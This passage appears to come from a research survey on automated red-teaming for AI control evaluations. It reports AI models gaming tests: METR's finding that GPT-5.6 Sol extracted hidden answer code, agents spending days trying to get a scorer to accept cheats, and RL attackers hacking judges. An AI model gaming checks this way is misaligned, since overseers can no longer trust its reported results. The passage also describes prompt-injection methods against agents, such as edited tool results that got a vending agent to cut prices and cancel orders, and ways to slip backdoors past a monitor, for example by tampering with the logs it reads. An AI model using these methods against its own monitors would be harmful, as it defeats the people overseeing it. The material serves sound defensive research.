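The exploring bandit had 77% more successes than random choice, and its successes were about as varied. The repeating bandit had five times as many successes as random choice, but they were more alike and contained fewer different requests than the exploring bandit's. It had concentrated on the subjects the target handled badly. It still succeeded with a larger number of different requests than random choice did, because it succeeded so often. The results followed the same pattern on two other targets.

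The repeating bandit is far more useful for finding a lower bound on the worst case, since it succeeded in 45% of rounds, compared with 16% for the exploring bandit. But a developer who wants a list of weaknesses to fix would learn more from the exploring bandit.

Some of what the bandits learned also transferred to another target. After training on Mistral-7B, a weaker model, the repeating bandit succeeded 25% of the time against Llama-3-70B without further training, and the exploring bandit 18%, compared with 9% for random choice. Zymet and colleagues suggest training on easy targets when a hard one yields too few successes to learn from, as a strict monitor would. Their three targets were all open models that are now fairly old, and a single judge model scored these runs.

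However, both bandits only recombine requests and tactics that people have already posted online, so neither can go beyond the collection. A control evaluation would need its own collection, and people have published far less about subverting monitors than about tricking chatbots.

### The chance of finding a new family

Testers who keep generating attacks need some way to tell when they have seen most of what a generator can produce. Suppose a prompted model has produced 200 successful attacks, and reviewers have sorted them into families. Five of the attacks are the only members of their families, and every other family has at least two. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War, is

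chance that the next success belongs to a new family ≈ families seen exactly once / number of successes = 5/200 = 2.5%

This works because any of the 200 attacks could have arrived last, and the last one would have introduced a new family only if no other attack belonged to that family. Five of the 200 attacks meet that condition.

Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, calls the quantity being estimated the missing mass:

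M₀ = Σ p_s, taken over every family s that has not yet appeared

where p_s is the probability that the generator's next success belongs to family s. The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error can be as high as about 0.61/n for a sample of n. With 200 attacks, this means a typical error of up to 5.6 percentage points in the worst case, though usually less.

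Testers can also work out the figure per attempt. If the 200 successes took 4,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new family is about 5/4,000, or one in 800. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) describes a method that keeps such an estimate for each of several sources to help decide where to send the next request. If testers ran a prompted model and a repeated search side by side, they could move their budget to whichever was still finding new families.

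The formula assumes independent draws from a fixed generator. A bandit violates that assumption because it changes its choices after every round and excludes the pairs that worked. Rewriting the instructions creates a different generator, which needs a new estimate. The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers divide attacks into families, since finer divisions produce more families with a single member.

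A low estimate is still no evidence of good coverage, because M₀ sums the generator's own probabilities. A family that the model would never propose, or would always refuse to write, has p_s = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. A generator that can produce 30 of 31 relevant families and one that can produce 30 of 3,000 could yield the same 200 attacks and the same estimate of 2.5%. Further sampling would bring the estimate close to zero in both cases without revealing any of the missing families.

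Finding those families takes a different source of ideas. Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with a set of conversations by paid human attackers. Of the 100 phrases most likely to make the chatbot's replies offensive, 37 did not appear in the human set. The human attackers' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the prompted generator, so they tested the chatbot's responses to offensive questions far more than the generator did.

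Testers can make a similar comparison on purpose by withholding a list of families that people have found and counting how many the generator rediscovers. If it misses eight out of twenty, a Good–Turing figure of 2.5% shows only that the generator now rarely produces new families. Rediscovering all twenty is better evidence, but it still does not cover families that neither people nor the model has found.

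## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to attack

Zymet and colleagues' bandit learned which requests and tactics to combine, but the model that wrote the attacks stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning can train that model too, which raises the success rate but tends to make the attacks more alike. Much of the engineering described below is meant to raise the success rate while keeping the attacks varied.

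### One reward for each goal

In 2022, Perez and colleagues trained an attacker with RL, rewarding it whenever a classifier judged the chatbot's reply offensive. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar method as a baseline in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5, and its target was GPT-4 Turbo. In 96% of attempts, the attacker drew a reply that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged, but it kept writing nearly the same attack. Without RL, the same model wrote varied attacks that worked 1% of the time.

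Their own method has two steps. First, a language model proposes many goals and writes a yes-or-no question for each to check whether a reply meets it. Then RL trains the attacker to reach whichever goal it is given. A judge model answers the question, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is the success reward. A trick that works for only one goal therefore earns little reward on the others.

Beutel and colleagues also wanted varied attacks for each goal. During training, the attacker writes five attacks in a row and can see its earlier ones. Each new attack gets a higher reward the less it resembles the most similar earlier one. Attacks with the same goal share a subject, so the researchers remove the part of each attack's vector that reflects the goal and compare only the rest, which they call style. The attacker could still make its attacks look varied by padding them with random text,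 so long attacks get a lower reward.

The full reward multiplies these parts:

R = success × similarity to an example attack × difference from earlier attacks × length term

The similarity part applies only to the first attack in a series, and the difference part only to later ones. Multiplying the parts' scores stops the attacker from neglecting one part to do well on another. Suppose a repeated attack scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference, while a new kind scores 0.6 and 0.3. Adding the scores would favour repetition, 1.0 to 0.9, but multiplying them favours the new kind, 0.18 to 0.09.

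The table gives averages over three training runs, which varied considerably.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| RL, rewarded for any flagged reply | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| RL, with a reward for each goal | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| RL, with a reward for each goal and for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

These success rates count any reply that the moderation filter flagged. When Beutel and colleagues counted only replies that met the attacker's assigned goal, success fell to 15% for the third attacker and 3% for attackers trained to write a series. The attackers had been rewarded both for triggering the filter and for meeting the goal, and they largely neglected the goal because triggering the filter was easier. Their attacks varied more in style, but the results are little evidence of how well they covered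 the listed goals.

The problem did not appear in a second experiment, on prompt injection, where the question for each goal was the only measure of success. RL raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%, depending on the version, with nearly as much overall diversity as prompting. To get an attacker to pursue a particular harm, a control evaluation should probably reward it only for that harm.

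### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Beutel and colleagues used an attacker weaker than its target. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, to train GPT-Red, a prompt-injection attacker it announced in July 2026. According to Wallace, the RL run was very large and included some of OpenAI's ordinary training tasks so that the model would stay good at following instructions.

GPT-Red attacks an AI agent from outside, with text or images. It can change a single tool response, such as one search result or email, or a few unimportant files. An automatic check gives no reward for attacks that exceed these limits. GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original content it will edit or replace. It has no access to the target's weights. After an attack, it sometimes receives a record of everything the target did, often with the probabilities the target assigned to its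 own words, which is more information than most outside attackers would have.

GPT-Red can test drafts of an attack on the target before submitting one. It saves a draft, sends it to the target, reads the response and a judge's feedback, and revises. It can also write programs that try many variants at once. Wallace tested the value of this practice separately, using a model with no attack training. For the same number of queries, revising a draft repeatedly worked better than writing independent drafts, especially with many queries.

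GPT-Red can still make these practice queries after training, so its success rates reflect the ability to practice on the exact system it is about to attack. A deployed model might not have this advantage.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, which means training an attacker and a defender at the same time, each against the other. One round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defending model, a place for the attack and a harmful goal.
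2. The attacker practises against that defender and submits one attack.
3. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
4. The attacker earns a reward for succeeding, the defender for resisting and for finishing the user's task.
5. RL updates both models.

If the defender were rewarded only for resisting attacks, it could learn to ignore every email, which would make it safe but useless. Another way to prevent this, described in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), is to mix harmless requests into the defender's training and reward helpful answers to them. That system also alternates between training the attacker and the defender, keeping one fixed while the other trains. *ACEA* (2026) lists five academic systems that train attackers and defenders together. In some, a single model plays both roles. Others keep the roles separate so that training for one does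 not interfere with the other.

In a smaller experiment, Wallace followed an attacker and a defender through a long self-play run. The attacker's success rate rose each time it found a new approach and dipped as the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better against every saved version of the defender, including the earliest. By contrast, the final ring attack on KataGo worked poorly against early versions of the program. Wallace's attacker seems to have kept its old methods as it learned new ones, although the experiment involved simpler tasks than GPT-Red's.

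### People, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red

OpenAI took its human baseline from a public contest held in late 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, contestants had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action and not reveal it in its final reply.

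OpenAI rebuilt the contest internally, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-5.5, which had no attack training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without practising. It did much better with practice queries, but GPT-Red still beat it when both had the same number of queries. GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes partly from practising and partly from its attack training.

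The contestants could also rehearse, and they made about four attempts for every attack they submitted for judging. Across all 13 models, 13% of their submissions succeeded, but only 3% of their attempts did. OpenAI's 13% is for GPT-5.1 alone, so the match may be a coincidence. If OpenAI's figure is also a rate per submission, it describes a typical entry from a crowd of mixed ability, and an expert team with plenty of time for each scenario would presumably do better. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and that contestants could choose where to focus.

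Wallace cautions that GPT-Red is not universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The comparison could hardly have shown this advantage, because the organisers had already chosen the scenarios, the harmful actions and where each attack would go. Contestants supplied only the attack itself. In a control evaluation, a person's most valuable contribution may be to notice an opportunity that the designers overlooked.

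Another test came closer to isolating the effect of training. GPT-Red and an unmodified GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attack a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in the ten data-theft scenarios described earlier. OpenAI had kept these scenarios out of training and ran each attacker three times. The two attackers made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on harder ones.

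If the test had included only easy scenarios, a very expensive training run would have seemed to bring no benefit. Against weak safeguards, a control team may likewise learn as much from a prompted model as from an RL-trained one, so prompting is a sensible first step. The result is encouraging for RL, but it comes from ten scenarios and one small target model.

GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new one to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Practising on a good simulation can therefore be enough to attack the real system successfully, at least when that system is as exposed as this one.

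### Old attacks and new ones

The results for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, are better evidence for using learned attackers than the contest with people is. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest against GPT-5.6, the only recorded success was a scoring mistake. GPT-Red, writing new attacks for similar scenarios, still succeeded a little under 4% of the time, so a developer with only the human attacks would have reported a success rate of zero and missed this weakness.

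The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that even with a 3.8% failure rate, a sizeable number of attacks succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. The result also depends heavily on which attacks are used. OpenAI gives a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in a chat message instead of a file or web page. On other tests kept out of GPT-5.6's training, including one built from GPT-Red's strongest attacks, the model's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Wallace warns that noisy labels and ambiguous cases keep some of these scores below 100%.

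GPT-Red was trained against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red could practise on it during the test but had not been trained against it. The rate of just under 4% may therefore be too low. Patched versions of KataGo also looked safe until someone trained a new attacker against them.

All of these results come from OpenAI, which built the attacker, most of the targets, the rebuilt scenarios and the training environments, and has a commercial interest in showing that its newer models are robust. It keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments. Beutel and colleagues' results also come from OpenAI researchers testing an OpenAI model.

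### Training against a frozen defender

Wallace also tried training an attacker without training the defender. The resulting attackers worked well mainly against the defender they had trained against and worse against others. They were also more prone to mode collapse, the tendency to repeat a few kinds of output. Wallace describes this experiment only briefly and gives no data, but it is relevant because testers who train an attacker against fixed safeguards would be using the same set-up.

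*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) also compared attackers, using 1,000 different starting prompts. The attacker that trained alone drifted towards a few dominant themes whatever the prompt, while the self-play attacker's themes stayed varied.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) of Microsoft trained one attacker against a frozen defender and another against a defender that retrained after every second attacker update. After 12 updates, the first attacker kept 50% of its initial variety and the second kept 89%.

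That gap probably overstates the benefit of a moving defender, since each figure comes from a single training run. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* covers three earlier runs with the same kind of moving defender. In all three, the attacker's variety fell below 75% by the twelfth update and was between 61% and 63% after 24 updates. Meanwhile, the share of harmful requests for which the attacker's first try worked rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, so an early check would have been misleading.

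Tava traces the narrowing mainly to the way training rewards success. For each harmful request, the attacker writes 16 attacks, and each earns r = 1 if it works and r = 0 if it fails. The training program then gives every attack a score:

A = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

If four of the 16 attacks work, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the wording of successful attacks more likely and the wording of failed attacks less likely. The score does not depend on whether an attack is new.

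The successful attacks in a batch were more alike than the batch as a whole, so learning from them makes the next batch less varied. Attacks closest to an earlier success also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those closest to an earlier failure. This advantage persisted after the defender had retrained, which may be why retraining delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. Tava does not claim to have proven the cause, since that would take an experiment that changed the reward. The models were also small, with a 14-billion-parameter attacker.

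Training the defender did not prevent collapse at OpenAI either. In early self-play runs with a single defender, Wallace's attackers often settled on a narrow class of attack. Using many defenders with different strengths worked better, because the attacker had to find each one's weaknesses. In one run, the attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks it found for one often failed on others. None of the nine was learning, so using varied defenders can apparently provide some of the benefit of training them. For a control evaluation, freezing several versions of a monitor would be much simpler than training them all.

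### A specialist for one target

A narrow attacker can still be useful. Testers checking whether one particular set of safeguards would hold want the strongest attack on those safeguards, even if it wouldn't work anywhere else.

During self-play, the defenders change and may become very different from the deployed safeguards, so the attacker may spend training on defenses that the deployed safeguards don't have. An attacker could instead be trained through self-play first, then against the exact safeguards under test. *Learning to Attack and Defend* uses the opposite order, starting with a frozen defender and then alternating between training the attacker and the defender, because its goal is a better defender.

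Specialising becomes a problem when the safeguards change. If an attack fails against the new version, the developer may have blocked only the one kind of attack the specialist had learned, as with the patched KataGo. Failure by a generalist would be somewhat better evidence that the new safeguards work, since the generalist would have tried more than one approach, but a proper test would still require training a new attacker.

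Mode collapse can also weaken a test of one fixed target. An attacker that settles on an approach with a 30% success rate may stop trying alternatives before it finds one that works 60% of the time. Its rewards would rise steadily and then plateau, much as they would in a successful run. Several training runs from different starting points would reduce this risk, as they did for the Go attackers.

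### Slingshot

Training a specialist can also take little compute. Slingshot, the attacker in *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026), needed only 156 hours of computing on data-centre GPUs. It is a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and its target is a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The target runs a company's tools for email, banking, travel and messaging. Slingshot has no tools and tries to persuade the target to use its tools in ways it would normally refuse. A program checks whether the forbidden action took place, so the count of successes doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

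If only successful attacks had been rewarded, an untrained attacker would rarely have received any reward. Nellessen and Kachman therefore added a judge's rating of each attempt's coherence to the reward, and reduced the reward if the target refused or ended the conversation, or if the attacker wrote gibberish. They also split the attacker's practice equally between a version of the target with ordinary instructions and one instructed to watch for attacks. An attacker may make no progress if it practises only on a hard target, but what it learns from an easy target alone may not work on a harder one.

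Slingshot succeeded in 67.0% of attempts on 41 tasks it had not trained on, with 100 attempts per task. The same model without RL succeeded in 1.7%, even with instructions on how to attack. The baseline was bound to be low, because Nellessen and Kachman had picked tasks on which an untrained attacker succeeded in no more than 6% of attempts. They had also dropped tasks on which it never succeeded, which may have been the hardest. They made both the training and test tasks by changing names and wording in the same set of hand-written scenarios, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks. These choices do not fully explain the gain of 65 percentage points, but Slingshot might do considerably worse on tasks chosen in another way.

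Slingshot's 67% average also combines tasks it usually beat with tasks it almost never did. With ten attempts per task, its success rate was 80.4%. If it had a 67% chance on every attempt at every task, ten attempts would almost never all fail, so it must have beaten most of the 41 tasks reliably and about eight of them hardly ever. A control team would want to know which eight, since the safeguards held on those tasks.

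Slingshot collapsed as well. Separate training runs ended with variations on one style of attack, and an attacker that could send up to three messages did only slightly better than one limited to a single message. The style worked on some targets that Slingshot had never met and failed on others, as a selection of the results shows:

| Target | Untrained, neutral instructions | Untrained, instructions to attack | Slingshot |
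|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (training target) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Slingshot's 56.0% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash is less impressive given that an untrained model reached 40.7% by making its requests directly. Nellessen and Kachman had chosen the tasks because they were difficult against Qwen, and many were evidently not difficult against Gemini. Slingshot's success also did not follow model family, since it did far better against DeepSeek's and Google's models than against a larger Qwen.

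They suggest that models share weaknesses when their makers use similar safety methods and data. The table is consistent with this but doesn't test it. Nellessen and Kachman say they are releasing their code and trained models, so other researchers can check the results, which is not possible with GPT-Red.

The last three rows show that an attacker trained against one model can be misleading when used to test another. Someone who used Slingshot to test GPT-5 Nano would have measured a 0.3% success rate and might have concluded that the model was very hard to attack. The same attacking model without any RL succeeded about eight times as often.

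## Reward hacking: when the attacker beats the scorer

Slingshot's successes were genuine, because a program checked whether the target had carried out the forbidden action. Many scorers are less reliable, and training can make their mistakes more common. If a scorer wrongly credits a rare kind of harmless output, the error matters little while attackers produce that output only by accident, but RL makes the output more likely once it earns reward.

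Suppose an untrained attacker genuinely attempts an attack in 99% of runs, and 5% of those attempts succeed. In the other 1% of runs, it produces harmless output, which the scorer wrongly counts as a success 40% of the time. The measured attack success rate is 5.4%, and more than nine in ten recorded successes are real, so anyone who checked the scorer at this stage would probably be satisfied. But the harmless output earns eight times as much reward on average as a genuine attempt. If training raises the share of runs with harmless output to 95%, the measured success rate rises to 38% while the true rate falls to 0.25%. The attacker doesn't need to intend to cheat, because training responds only to the reward.

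Training doesn't find every scoring error, since RL can reinforce only what the attacker tries. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained language models against judge models and tried to predict which kinds of wrong answer would spread. In one run, a model that had not been seeded with these kinds of answer produced them only 5 times in 76,800 samples, and none spread. The paper measures hacking as the rise in wrongly accepted answers since the start of training, so the judge's initial mistakes don't count. Control testers could make the same comparison by testing the untrained attacker with the same scorer.

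### Proxy rewards

A proxy reward is a reward that stands in for something harder to measure. In a control evaluation, the scorer's verdict is a proxy for real harm that gets past the safeguards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when such a substitution can go wrong. Write J_proxy(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J_true(π) for its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

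J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes the true result worse. In the example above, π is the untrained attacker and π′ is the trained one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic (true value 1) to cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy omits the kitchen but is unhackable, because a set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is never worth less to the owner.

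Such safe simplifications are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. An imperfect scorer that distinguishes between attacks is therefore hackable in principle. The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, but not that training will find it. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, which slightly favours using a short list of human-written attacks.

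*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far training can go before the true result gets worse, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers had a large "gold" reward model label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then trained a language model to maximize the score from one of the smaller models. That score kept rising during training, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

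They measured how far the trained model had moved from the original by a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

RL: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both the height of the peak and how far optimisation can go before the gold score falls. Larger reward models had a smaller β. But finding the peak requires a second measurement that is more trusted than the proxy, and in a control evaluation this is usually the part that takes the most resources.

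Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to actively manipulate the reward model, and they warn that the formulas may break down for models that can. The general pattern, in which true reward rises and then falls, has held up better than the specific numbers, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still starts from it. That paper defines over-optimisation as the stretch in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term reward hacking only if the trained policy ends up with less true reward than the policy it started from. Suppose training raises an attacker's true success rate from 5% to 20%, and further training lowers it to 15%. The attacker has over-optimised, but the evaluation is still a harder test than it would have been without training. If the rate falls below 5%, the testers would have done better with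 the untrained attacker.

### Breaking the rules of the test

The most obvious hack is to break the rules. For GPT-Red, Wallace describes cheating as editing parts of the defending agent's session that a realistic adversary could not reach. For example, an attacker might control some of the text on a web page but not the search tool that fetches the page. OpenAI therefore inserts each attack at a fixed place and sometimes limits its length or format. An automatic check, which uses both programs and language models, gives invalid attacks zero reward. Wallace calls this check highly effective, based on a qualitative assessment.

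An invalid result should earn zero reward if the attacker cheated, but should be excluded from training if the system malfunctioned. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia against the safeguards of a financial-services AI system. In one task, the attacker had to include a specified piece of personal information in a text and earned reward if a detector missed it. Texts that left the information out or changed a digit earned nothing, even if the detector flagged nothing. If the target returned an empty reply or the scorer's output was unreadable, Liu and colleagues recorded a failure and then removed the run from the training data, since a crashed server should not affect what the attacker learns.

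Cheating is harder to define in a control evaluation, because a misaligned model would break rules too. An attacker that tampers with the logs the monitor reads may have found the most serious weakness in the safeguards, while one that tampers with the file where the test program stores its results has found a weakness in the test. A reasonable criterion is to count tampering as a valid attack if the targeted component would also exist in deployment, and as cheating otherwise.

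### Ambiguous success conditions

GPT-Red's predecessors also found ways to win while following the rules. In some of OpenAI's environments, the defender is told never to output a certain kind of content, and a program checks its replies. Wallace reports that attackers commonly exploited edge cases in these graders. They made harmless requests whose natural answer broke the rule as the program applied it, even though a person might not have faulted the defender.

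OpenAI later collected attacks of this kind into one of the test sets for GPT-5.6, and says the attacks exploit ambiguity in the problem description or the reward function. GPT-5.6 may therefore score better on that set partly because it has learned how the grader interprets unclear instructions.

To address a related problem, OpenAI filters out chatbot requests that already contain the harmful material. Without the filter, RL would favour these requests because they succeed easily, even though they extract nothing new.

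A backdoor test also has edge cases. The attacker might leave an ordinary bug that accidentally allows access, or put a working backdoor in code that the program never runs. Testers can decide how to score such cases before training and give the scorer examples of each, although they won't think of them all. The dispute over KataGo's passes showed that people can disagree about whether a win is meaningful even when a computer can apply the rule unambiguously.

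### Fooling a judge model

When a judge model does the scoring, an output can earn reward just by looking like a success. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which language models were trained on school mathematics and graded by a judge that didn't have the correct answers. The judge passed more and more answers, but the share of correct answers stayed flat. In the paper's own experiments, models in training exploited weaker judges from the same model family sooner than stronger ones.

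Sometimes the exploit is crude. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt optimiser raised its score, without breaking any rule, by filling every explanation with meaningless terms that the judge weighted heavily.

The judge can also record a success because a reply is clearly bad, even if it has nothing to do with the goal. Liu and colleagues give a made-up example in which the goal is to obtain a cake recipe, but the target gives out someone's email address instead. In their real data, they selected 274 successes recorded by Claude Opus 4.8 where the judge's own explanation suggested this mistake. One of the researchers reviewed them by hand and found that all 274 were false. Because they had selected suspicious cases, this does not show how common the mistake is.

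*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judge models with human labels on 6,642 replies that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. To save effort, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that judges usually get right, so the judges are probably much more accurate on ordinary output. But an attack success rate counts flagged replies, so the result is still a serious problem for red-teaming.

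Human labels can also overstate an attack's success. The labellers in that study rated whether the model had tried to comply, so they counted even useless instructions as harmful. That standard would be too generous for a control evaluation, where a backdoor has to work to count as a success.

### Profiting from noise

Even a scorer with no systematic bias makes random mistakes, and a method that keeps whatever scores highest will keep some of them. Gao and colleagues work through a simple case in which the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both with a bell-shaped distribution. If an output scores above average, the share of its advantage that is real, on average, is

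variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent advantage is luck. This resembles the winner's curse when testers pick the best of 20 policies, but in training it recurs at every step. This noise exaggerates progress but doesn't reverse it, because higher-scoring outputs are still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore think the gold score fell mostly because of outputs unlike anything the smaller reward model had learned from.

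Noise does more damage when the scorer gives only a pass or a fail and the attacker has many tries. If a judge wrongly passes one harmless reply in 1,000, an attack that collects 10,000 replies per request will almost certainly record a success, even against a target that never complies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the methods, but the lowest after correction for false successes. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first one.

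### Three time horizons for one model

How testers treat cheating can affect the measurement more than anything else. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

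| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting a cheat as a failure ignores that the model might have been able to complete the task honestly. Discarding the cheats left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR instead used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

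In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a security incident involving OpenAI agents. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents had spent days trying to get a scorer to accept cheats.

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon measures capability, but testers must also decide how to count cheats in a control evaluation. Suppose that 1,000 runs produce 100 valid successes, 200 cheats and 700 failures. The attack success rate is 10% if cheats count as failures, 12.5% if testers discard them, and 30% if they count as successes. If the attacker had not been able to cheat, the same runs could have given any rate from 10% to 30%. The best way to find the actual rate is to close the loophole and repeat the 200 runs. METR believes that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model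 cheats, so clearer instructions might prevent some cheating.

### Auditing recorded successes

If testers don't know which successes are valid, they can have people check a random sample. Suppose the scorer records 300 successes in 1,000 runs, and reviewers find that 60 of 100 sampled successes are valid. The estimate is

valid success rate = recorded rate × valid share of the sample = 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%

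*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects its success rates in the same way. The valid share has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Multiplying by 0.30 gives a valid success rate between about 15% and 21%. This range reflects only sampling error. It is slightly too wide because the formula doesn't account for the reviewers having checked a third of the 300 successes. Checking all of them would eliminate the sampling error.

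The audit also does not cover the 700 recorded failures, some of which may be successes that the scorer missed. Even if reviewers check 100 of these at random and find no missed successes, the 95% upper bound on the share of missed successes is about 3%, or 21 of the 700 runs. That could add 2.1 percentage points to the valid success rate.

An audit can change which attacker looks strongest. Suppose a human-written plan records 220 successes in 1,000 runs, and 95% of them are valid. Its valid success rate is about 21%, so it may well be the better attacker, even though the learned attacker recorded 80 more successes. A comparison between attackers should therefore include a separate audit of each.

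### How hacking hides danger

False successes hinder the attacker's training, because updates that reinforce a false success don't improve a real attack. This problem is easy to overlook in a safety test, where making the safeguards look worse than they are may seem harmless.

The scoring method that Tava describes, which measures an attack's reward relative to its group, shows how this happens. If one of 16 attacks succeeds and the others fail, the successful attack scores about +3.9, and training makes it much more likely. If eight of the others also earn reward through a scoring error, all nine score only +0.9, so most of the reinforcement goes to the false successes. If all 16 earn the reward, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

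Removing the false successes afterwards corrects the count but doesn't recover the attacks that training would otherwise have found. In the opening example, the trained attacker's measured success rate was 38%, but its true rate was 0.25%. A careful audit would correct the reported rate to about 0.25%, and the developer might conclude that the safeguards were excellent, even though the untrained attacker had succeeded about 5% of the time. Something similar may have happened to Beutel and colleagues' attackers, which mostly neglected their assigned goals because a content filter was easier to trigger. After finding a serious scoring error, testers need to fix the scorer and train again.

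A scorer that misses successful attacks can also hide danger. Suppose the monitor and the scorer are similar language models that overlook the same subtle kind of backdoor. An attacker that tries one gets past the monitor but gets no reward, because the scorer records no harm. Training then steers the attacker away from the backdoors that the monitor can't detect. Padmakumar and colleagues tried a version of their method in which the target judged whether attacks on it had succeeded, which could cause this problem. In a control evaluation, the scorer should have information that the monitor lacks, such as the attacker's instructions or the results of running the code.

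### Rule checks, separate scorers and human audits

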